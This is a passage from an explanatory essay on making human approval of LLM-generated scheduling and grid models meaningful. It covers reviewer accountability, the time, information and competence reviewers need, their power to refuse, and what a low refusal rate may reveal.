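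Approvers also accept a role that other people rely on. Control room operators might not check the reserve rule again because they trust the expert's approval. If approvers never had to answer for their decisions, they would have less reason to read carefully or to refuse, and a company could collect approvals that meant nothing.

A fair test is whether a competent reviewer, with the approver's time and information, would have found the error. In the three-plant example, the plan has one plant running with 10 MW to spare. A grid expert should notice that within ten minutes, so the expert deserves some of the blame. But if someone makes the earlier heatwave edit on a full grid, lowering the normal line limits but not the emergency limits, a reviewer who sees only a summary with the new 60 MW figure could easily miss the error. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever decided that a summary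 was enough.

An approver who did nothing wrong should still have to explain what they checked, which is different from being punished. Too much punishment can make a system less safe because people hide their mistakes. The FAA partly addresses this by generally waiving penalties for pilots and others who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. A grid company could protect an expert who reports having approved a faulty model, so that the company can withdraw the model before the next hot day.

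### What a reviewer needs

An approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has enough time, the right information, relevant competence and the power to refuse. The AI Act requires human overseers to have competence and authority but sets no minimum time for review.

Time is the easiest to check. A reviewer with ten minutes couldn't read all 16,800 constraints in the earlier hundred-plant schedule, which would mean reading 28 per second. An expert could read the seven general rules that generate them, but would have no time left to check the data or look for a missing rule. The company should time a few careful reviews and use the results to set deadlines.

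The reviewer needs the original request, the confirmed numbers, the model and some sample plans. A reviewer who sees only the LLM's summary can't approve the model itself. The approval form should therefore state what the reviewer examined, for example, "I checked the crew-rest rules against five cases near the limit." The reviewer can defend that claim later, while a form marked only "model approved" could make a crew planner answerable for code they never saw.

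Each reviewer must be competent to check the part they sign for. A crew planner can answer for the rest rule and a modeller for the equations, but neither should sign for the other's part. The planted errors suggested earlier would test whether reviewers have this competence.

The power to refuse is the hardest to provide, because the expert can't realistically reject a schedule if the utility has no other one for the next hour. The company has to keep the last approved model ready, accept that its plan may cost more, and make sure that the expert's manager isn't judged on how many models go live.

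A low refusal rate can reveal a problem with the review. If one in five models that reach a reviewer is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 30 in a row are all correct is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. A reviewer who has approved 30 in a row has almost certainly approved a wrong one. Before blaming the reviewer, the company should find out what happened the last time someone refused a model.
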